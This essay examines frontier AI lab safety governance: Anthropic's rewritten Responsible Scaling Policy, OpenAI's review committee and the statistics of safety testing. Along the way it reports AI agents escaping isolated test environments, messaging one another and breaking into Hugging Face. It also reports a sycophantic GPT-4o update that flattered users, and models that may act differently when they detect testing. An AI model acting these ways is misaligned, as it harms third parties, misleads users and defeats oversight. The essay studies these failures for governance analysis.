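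OpenAI's handling of Astra may be harder to reconcile with this view. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it required stronger safeguards. A company that used its framework only to justify launches would have had good reason to avoid that finding. But the framework was not the only pressure on OpenAI. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had given two reasons for concern, which were early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as Astra neared the threshold. Astra would be much stronger evidence against the view if internal records showed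 that OpenAI would have strengthened the safeguards even without the incident.

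## The view that judgement should decide when risk cannot be measured

Knight's manufacturer cannot calculate the odds that his new factory will succeed, so he has to rely on his own judgement and bear the loss if he is wrong. Some people in AI think laboratories are in much the same position. To write a rule years ahead, a company has to guess which abilities will be dangerous, how it will test for them and what its rivals will be doing. If it guesses wrong, the rule can force a bad decision. On this view, accountable leaders should decide each case individually and publish their reasons.

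Karnofsky thinks a binding commitment can make it harder to do either the wrong thing or the right thing, depending on how well its writers anticipated the future. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, lists several early rules that proved unsuitable. The first version called for stricter protections once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help, but about a year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had described, did not warrant them. The company also dropped a required safety margin between the models it tested and the threshold, because nobody could predict the margin with confidence. A rule to test every three months had led staff to spend time on frequent testing that they could have spent improving the tests. But Anthropic fixed all of these problems by amending its rules, so they support flexible rules at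 least as well as they support judgement.

### What Anthropic promised and what it removed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further than those amendments. In the first RSP, Anthropic had committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not follow the safety procedures for their level of ability. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.

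Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0, in October 2024. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards on the grounds that this would add little risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The promise to pause was therefore always conditional. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct people who believed it was.

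| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the exception for rivals applies | No general duty to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections, with stronger ones at a higher threshold | At least ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of model weights by states | Protection due at higher levels of ability, in little detail | A recommendation for the whole industry |
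| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, with a written case on risks from misaligned models due at the lower one | Only the higher threshold, and no duty to write that case |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed without explanation |

Anthropic mainly replaced the duty to pause with duties to publish. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company can change but grades in public. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's released models and from any internal model that could pose significantly more risk. It must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body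 that can appoint directors.

Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has withheld so much that outsiders could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic must still delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

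Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July:

- Version 3.1 (April) stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it. The company now says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.
- Version 3.2 (April) gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (May) redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model now reaches it by replacing experts so scarce that there may be only hundreds of them.
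- Version 3.4 (July) required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but cut the number of employees guaranteed a fully unredacted copy to 200.

The AI research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed repeatedly. In version 3.0, it was the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In version 3.4 (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects AI to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI made significant contributions. It is also met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. It is not met if AI does a great deal of research but only keeps progress from slowing down.

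### Whether one company's pause helps

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that the total risk depends on every developer. If the company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

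In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Kaplan's remarks and objects that the change is larger than it sounds. Under version 2, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if a rival was crossing a dangerous threshold, but now it can cross one first. He fears that Anthropic will use less careful rivals as an excuse to go ahead with almost anything.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real. But they think a pause would have credibly signalled danger and might have moved others to act, whereas a report that admits to unacceptable risk while justifying deployment will not get the same reaction. They also argue that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it.

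Karnofsky thought that, in the politics of early 2026, a lone pause would backfire by making Anthropic look deluded and helping its rivals recruit and raise money. He also thought that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. These are guesses about how governments and competitors would react, and no leading laboratory had tested them with a long and costly pause. Even if he is right, the argument works best for a model that adds little to the danger from existing ones, and is much weaker for the first model to have some dangerous ability, because rivals may need months to match it and that time could be useful.

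### The grey zone

Second, Karnofsky now thinks there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. METR's original proposal assumed that tests would show when a model had become dangerous, so that a company could stop and convince others to stop too.

Karnofsky's example is the ASL-3 decision, which Anthropic made because it was unsure how much risk Claude Opus 4 posed. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial and much other work, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk of helping novices build weapons was high. A company that had promised to pause as soon as it could no longer rule out the risk might have to stay paused for years, without evidence to persuade a sceptical government. Karnofsky therefore doubts that any single threshold comes early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to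 persuade other people.

But a rule about the burden of proof is most useful in the grey zone, because almost any procedure will reach the right answer when the evidence is clear. Under the old RSP's rule, doubt about a model led to stronger protection. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that he liked the new emphasis on transparent reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

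Anthropic replies that its regular Risk Reports will describe the danger as it rises. One of the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) is that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning that a model secretly pursues harmful goals in most situations, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, each with the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they don't share the same weakness. Readers can look for a shared weakness in these arguments, which would be harder if the report gave only a percentage. But none of these descriptions of likelihood commits Anthropic to a particular action.

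### Pressure on the people who judge

Karnofsky's third argument builds on the pressure he felt under the old RSP to find that models fell below the higher thresholds. He thinks it is easier to be honest in a Risk Report because it only has to describe the risk, whatever it is, while a safety case has to show that the company has met a standard.

On 10 February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds. It admitted that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it abolished the lower threshold. Karnofsky would say the rule had become hard to apply and needed replacing, while a sceptic would say the company removed a threshold just as it was about to reach it. The dates fit both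 readings, although Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025.

If the consequences of a finding distort judgement, unwelcome findings should become more common once their consequences are milder. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the remaining AI research threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Under the old RSP, such a finding could have required a pause, so the filing is evidence for Karnofsky's argument. But companies selling shares also have legal reasons to disclose what they know, and Anthropic was under outside scrutiny. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated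 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Even with the pause removed, a company is still under pressure not to call its own model dangerous, because that may drive away customers or attract regulators. Williams and Freund describe the new system as Anthropic "grading its own homework", because the company sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses the redactions. Karnofsky eventually wants outsiders to do more of the judging, but says that impartial reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

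Anthropic gave METR, an outside reviewer, extensive access to private data and let it publish its main conclusions freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public can therefore read METR's assessment of Anthropic's judgement but can't check much of the evidence behind that assessment.

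### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI argues for deciding one release at a time, which it calls iterative deployment. In the 2025 statement that described its handling of GPT-2 as outsized caution, it argued that AI improves continuously, so the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next model. Society also gets time to adapt to each step. If OpenAI is right, a company that waits for proof of safety before releasing a model may never get it, because some of the evidence exists only after release.

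Judging risk from experience works well for harms that are frequent, visible and repairable. Spam, bad medical advice and new jailbreaks soon leave a record, which turns some of Knight's uncertainty into measurable risk. Experience is a poor guide to catastrophes, because a year without one hardly helps anyone tell a small risk from one ten times larger. The probability of a year without a disaster is 99% if the annual risk is 1%, and still 90% if the annual risk is 10%.

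A defender can reply that near misses are much more common than disasters, and that a company can start with a few trusted customers and withdraw access if it sees trouble. Both points are reasonable while the model runs on the company's own servers, but they don't help once the weights are public. Gradual release also comes too late to reveal dangers that arise when staff first use a new model internally. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage mainly concerns this internal use, where a model might influence how the company trains and tests its successors.

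### Trust after a broken promise

Leaders who ask for discretion need people to trust them, and Anthropic's rewrite of its RSP damaged that trust. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the old RSP when they decided whether to support Anthropic. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, concedes that the company's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and calls this poor judgement.

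Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the RSP, and that critics should judge a revision on its merits. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, and he doesn't want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. But he objects that outsiders enforced the promise through public anger, so Anthropic can't cite that anger as a reason to make fewer promises. He suggests that the company say it "intends" to do things instead of using the word "commit".

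This is a serious problem for the judgement view, which relies on accountability instead of rules. Customers, employees and regulators can hold leaders to account only if they can compare what the leaders did with what they said beforehand. The Roadmap allows a little of this comparison. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, and said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was harder than the ones Anthropic completed in April, but the company again assessed its own success.

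### Decisions that no rule requires

If leaders are really using judgement, they should sometimes hold back a model that no rule forbids them to release. Their decisions should also change with the evidence, and they should give reasons specific enough that others could show whether those reasons were wrong. If their judgement always favours release, outsiders cannot distinguish it from commercial interest.

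Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model is an early case of judgement deciding. No clause of the RSP is known to have required the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies now need to slow down. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei, the chief executive, may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The decision therefore depends on his judgement, which supporters of this view want and critics worry about. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September, after earlier slowdowns, that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

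A six-week delay is also a weak test of whether leaders will accept a large loss. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Mowshowitz has set a harder test. He promises to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period in a way that significantly hurts the company. Karnofsky does not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP, but he can imagine circumstances in which a lone pause would be right. He has described those circumstances in a private document, so outsiders cannot yet use them to judge Anthropic's decisions.

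## Who decides, and who can say no

If the decision rests on leaders' judgement, it matters whose judgement it is and whether anyone can overrule it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all separate the staff who assess a model from the executives who approve its release. The assessors might be able to veto a release, or they might only advise on it. They might also be able to delay it by asking for more evidence, which is a weaker power than a veto but can matter a good deal in practice.

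The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers a rough standard. Under it, developers should base go/no-go decisions on whether they judge the risks acceptable. A board committee or independent body should oversee the process, and someone such as a head of internal audit should tell the board whether it works. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared eight companies' arrangements with the Code. It found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. None of the Code's measures that the institute lists requires a company to give its safety reviewers a veto, so the other five companies have decided for themselves whether to grant one.

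OpenAI has two sets of rules: its own *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement that set conditions for OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

| Company and date of rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can stop or reverse it | Safety reviewers' power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies heavily on rivals' models | The officer shares the decision; the experts advise |
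| OpenAI (April and October 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone he designates | Board, and its Safety and Security Committee | The group advises; the committee can halt a release |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Not specified | "Appropriate governance function" | No separate body named | Unclear |
| Meta (July 2025) | Assessment team, with research and product staff | A leadership team, members not named | No separate body named | Advice |
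| xAI (August 2025) | Not specified | Not specified | No separate body named | None described |

A missing name in the fourth column means that nobody has the job of intervening, though a board can normally overrule its chief executive whatever the safety policy contains.

At Meta, a multidisciplinary group reviews the assessment only "as needed". The leadership team can then approve the release, ask for more tests or halt it. xAI assigns an owner to each risk but does not explain how it reaches a decision. Its policy also allows that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. That judgement could be reasonable, but it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for it. Google DeepMind's policy has also been vague on this point since the company stopped naming its review councils.

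Google has let reviewers reject deals elsewhere. Its cloud division's committee turned down the credit-scoring deal in 2020, for example. But one client's contract is much easier to give up than a flagship model.

### Two decision-makers at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's current policy, colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft Risk Report before it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, which looks like a veto. However, the policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who can remove the officer. If the chief executive can, the officer may find it hard to refuse him.

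The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. The Future of Life Institute says that under the policy's 2025 version, decisions went to both bodies before the company moved forward. The current version requires the two decision-makers to share their decision "promptly" after approving the report. They must include the internal feedback, so directors should at least see any written objections from staff.

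The exception is a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, for which the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is the clearest outside veto in the policy, but whether it applies depends on how Anthropic argues its case. A report concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms doesn't need their approval, but one that acknowledges high risk and attributes it to the industry does. The rule sends the most worrying cases to more people, but it also gives executives a reason to avoid describing the risk as high.

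The timing weakens some of the other checks. Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with each model, although it must analyse a significantly more capable model separately. If staff start using a powerful model internally between reports, Anthropic has to reconsider in the next report whether that decision was reasonable. When the policy calls for outside reviewers, they receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so for now they can criticise a decision more easily than they can prevent it. Anthropic hopes that in future they will finish before the board's review.

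Employees can report suspected breaches without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one board member must receive it. This protects employees who think the company has broken its policy, but it is less useful to those who think the chief executive has made a terrible decision that the policy allows.

### An adviser and a committee at OpenAI

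OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. Once a model is under review, the group can recommend deployment, request more tests or find the safeguards insufficient, but its conclusions are only recommendations, and it must try to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Its members serve one-year terms, which OpenAI's leadership can renew, and its chair settles any disagreement within the group.

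The group also cannot hold up a launch by withholding its opinion. A chief executive might need to go ahead without that opinion to deal with an urgent safety problem, but he could also do so to meet a launch date.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General describes a much stronger check. Since the October 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit has controlled OpenAI's business, which is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. In these decisions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

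On paper, this is the strongest veto at any of the five companies. OpenAI had announced before the agreement that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board. The veto comes from powers that the board granted in September 2024, which the agreement refers to, rather than from the safety framework. The Attorney General agreed not to oppose the restructuring on the condition that the committee keep those powers, and OpenAI must notify his office before making any material change to them.

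The Preparedness Framework, read alone, gives a different impression of who has the last word. It gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions, while leadership makes "all final decisions" unless the board reverses them. In May, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach. The same day, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, which refers readers to the older document for details of deployment governance. The new document also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risks for EU purposes. The documents are compatible if the chief executive decides first and the committee can then stop him, but OpenAI has not put that sequence into its main safety policy.

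The committee's veto also depends on what counts as a matter of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, points out that OpenAI has not published how it interprets the phrase. The contract between the nonprofit and the company presumably defines it, and the Attorney General is entitled to a copy, but the public has not seen the contract.

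### The committee's two formal delays

The best evidence of how the committee uses its power comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that many other times the committee had asked for information before its final review, and waiting for it had delayed the model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

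If Kolter is right, a committee with no product to sell changed the timing of several releases, which suggests that OpenAI's formal reviews do more than record decisions already made. The committee apparently caused the smaller delays without using its veto. A model could not be released until the committee was satisfied, so answering its questions took time. The Safety Advisory Group has less power to delay a release, because leadership can decide without waiting for answers to its questions.

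But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, notes that the public lacks details of when and why the committee acted. Two formal delays are hard to interpret without knowing whether the committee reviewed five models or fifty. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, since executives may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays that barely affected the company. A request to hold back a finished model for six months while a rival launched would be a much better test of whether executives defer to the committee.

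The committee may also lack the means to find problems on its own. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The committee consists of part-time board members. Under the arrangement OpenAI announced, company leaders brief them on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can request more information, but only if it knows what to ask about.

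It therefore matters who prepares the evidence inside the company. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness team compiled the safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes that and says the team remains. Even a reorganization that kept the same staff could affect the reviews if they now reported to managers responsible for launching products.

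The committee's independence has been another weak point. As of September, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. That year, OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are featured as customers on OpenAI's website. California's agreement required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the nonprofit board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists essentially the same condition.

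The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. This arrangement seems to satisfy the condition. It also gives the committee a second member who can judge technical evidence without owing a duty to the company's board, though it does not give him a staff.

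### Decisions that never reach the top

Charts of decision-making authority mostly cover what happens when someone proposes a release, but OpenAI's most serious known failure of 2026 happened during testing, before any release decision. Its models, running as agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Not For Private Gain has assembled a timeline from public disclosures. In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents from separate test environments exchanging messages but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack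 on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

The important decisions were to keep an evaluation running in June and to restart evaluations in July, and neither looked like a decision to deploy anything. OpenAI's framework covers some models that the company uses only internally, so the Safety Advisory Group could have had a role. But a responder who thinks a problem is contained has little reason to call in senior reviewers. Nobody has said publicly whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier escapes. If it did not know about them, its power to halt a model could not have helped.

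*Not For Private Gain* concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to judge in hindsight, since the people who saw odd messages in May did not know what would follow. But by July the agents had crashed a server, and an employee later acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Requiring a senior person to approve a restart would have been reasonable at that point.

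In reply, OpenAI says that retrospective tests suggest the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. It paused some frontier training for two weeks afterwards and has said that its Safety and Security Committee will oversee the investigation. The pause shows that somebody at OpenAI could stop training once the company understood the danger, but it doesn't show who had the authority, or the duty, to stop the evaluation in June.

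OpenAI's announcement about Astra also leaves out who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. On 1 September, the company wrote that "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk" for release, and promised more details in the system card. The announcement gives a good deal of evidence about the model, including a 91.5% refusal rate on a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help. It does not mention the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or the committee's approval, though both may have happened as the rules require.

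### Counting the refusals

These arrangements give each of the three views some support. Kolter's testimony is evidence that formal review can change when a model comes out, but not yet evidence that written thresholds can. His committee can act whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, so the two formal delays may have been unrelated to thresholds. OpenAI's framework lets its chief executive ignore advice. That fits the view that frameworks mostly record decisions made on other grounds, but it isn't evidence that he has ignored advice.

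The judgement view depends on identifiable people who can answer for their decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI meet that requirement better than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, since their policies at least specify who decides. The Hugging Face attack is still a problem for this view, because holding a chief executive accountable for a launch does little good if a responder several levels below him makes the dangerous decision and may not recognize it as dangerous.

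A count of overruled recommendations would help decide between these views. Each laboratory could publish how many models its safety reviewers assessed, how often they advised against release or asked for a delay, and how often leadership went ahead anyway. The planned launch dates would show whether a safety delay had postponed the release or the product would have been late anyway.

A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because reviewers who expect to lose may soften their advice before writing it down. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is instructed to be as non-disruptive as possible, which could unintentionally have this effect. Early drafts and internal objections would therefore be more informative than final recommendations. Much of this record should exist, because Anthropic already sends its internal feedback to the board and the Trust, and OpenAI's framework requires it to document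 the advisory group's decisions and reasoning.

Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the board resolution that defines the Safety and Security Committee's powers, a record of when the committee used them, and an account of what the company told the committee about the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. The obvious place to publish these is the public report on its mission that OpenAI must issue at least once a year under its agreement with the California Attorney General. The agreement does not require the report to include any of these records.

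## What counts as evidence when the decision is made

The people who approve or delay a release mostly rely on evidence that others have collected for them. It is mainly of five kinds:

- Automated tests give each new model the same questions or tasks and score the results.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good that help is.
- Trials with human participants, or uplift trials, compare people who have the model's help with people who do not.
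- Usage data records how real users behave. In an A/B test, for example, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users.
- Staff impressions come from employees who have worked with the model.

Anthropic used automated tests, red-teaming and trials to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview could help someone make biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. More than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4, the score for rare insights of world-leading quality. In one trial, 12 biologists using the model had up to 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Their protocols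 averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Ten biologists using the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged 6.6.

Anthropic decided to protect the model as if it could help novices with known weapons, but judged that it could not yet help expert teams create far worse new ones. It based the judgement about new weapons mainly on evidence from red-teamers and trial participants. The red-teamers found the model poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones, and no participant in the trial produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Anthropic gave automated tests less weight. The model's average score on a test of RNA design would have put it in the top quarter of human specialists, but Anthropic treats that skill as an early indicator rather than proof.

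Companies also have to decide which trial results are worrying, and they can change their minds. Anthropic used to regard an average below 4.5 critical errors in the virus trial as an important sign of growing ability. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lowered this threshold to 1.8, on the grounds that this better reflects how hard it is to carry out a complex protocol in a laboratory. Opus 4.6 averaged more errors than either threshold, so the change did not affect its assessment. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is below the old threshold but not the new one. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, estimates that an average of four critical errors implies a flawless protocol about 2% of the time. That holds only if the errors are independent, and he notes that the true chance could be zero if some errors always happen.

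### What a clean test result proves

If a model fails at a constant rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
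|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that fails on average once in every thousand uses has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure, though the true failure rate after such a result may well be zero. The last column multiplies the rate by the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this calculation as a first approximation, but warns that it does not model people who adapt their attacks.

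Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If they think a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, should raise their confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 93%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should raise it only to 56%. Public tests can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

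Larger tests help only up to a point. If the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test of 100,000 prompts with no failures would less than double the odds that a company had halved the rate. Hardly anyone has measured how often AI helps with weapons of mass destruction, so Kaur does not claim that such help is that rare. But if it is, she thinks the field should rely on other evidence instead of asking for bigger tests.

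Skilled red-teaming could provide some of that evidence. Suppose a red team would succeed nine times in ten against a dangerous model and one time in ten against a safe one. A single failed attempt would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the team would succeed equally often against both models, a failed attempt provides no evidence about which one it is facing. These numbers are illustrative, and a laboratory would need to know both success rates for its own red team to use the method.

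Testers also have to decide when to stop. If they stop once no new problem has appeared for a while, a lucky run can end the testing too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a failure nobody has seen before. Testers can update the bound as results come in and stop once it falls below a limit they set beforehand. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed pool.

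### When tests differ from real use

Test questions are rarely independent, as the 3/*n* rule requires them to be. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions and found that dangerous mistakes clustered on a few questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them made a high-risk error on it. Without those few questions, the results would have looked much more reassuring. Similarly, if 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 50 basic requests, they may provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials, for which the rule gives an upper bound of 6%.

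Real users may also send requests that are more likely to cause failures than the ones in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that even a perfectly representative test can miss problems, because a deployed model often handles many thousands of times as many requests as the test. The paper proposes scoring each request's risk on a continuous scale, instead of only counting failures, and extrapolating from a small test to the scale of deployment. This helps with the difference in scale, but the forecast could still be misleading if the test requests are unlike those real users send.

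Attackers make the problem worse because they repeat and share prompts that work instead of choosing them at random. Models can also infer that they are being tested and behave differently. In all these cases, 3/*n* may still be a good bound on the failure rate under test conditions, but the rate in real use could be much higher, and no one can calculate how much higher from the test result alone.

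### Two launches of GPT-4o

More trials take more time, which OpenAI's testers lacked when the company launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The launch was the first big chance to apply the company's Preparedness Framework. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

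OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the schedule had been squeezed and that this was not the best way to do them. The team had rehearsed, and had agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The company promised to allow more time in future.

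The fallback plan is a reasonable answer to the charge that the tests could not have mattered, since a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, although it would still have launched one in May. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing in the report suggests that the tests missed a catastrophic danger. The episode is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI treated the tests than of any harm from rushing them.

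A year later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated tests had generally looked good and that users in A/B tests seemed to like the update, but that some expert testers, in informal sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", had said the model "felt" slightly off.

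OpenAI launched the GPT‑4o update because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

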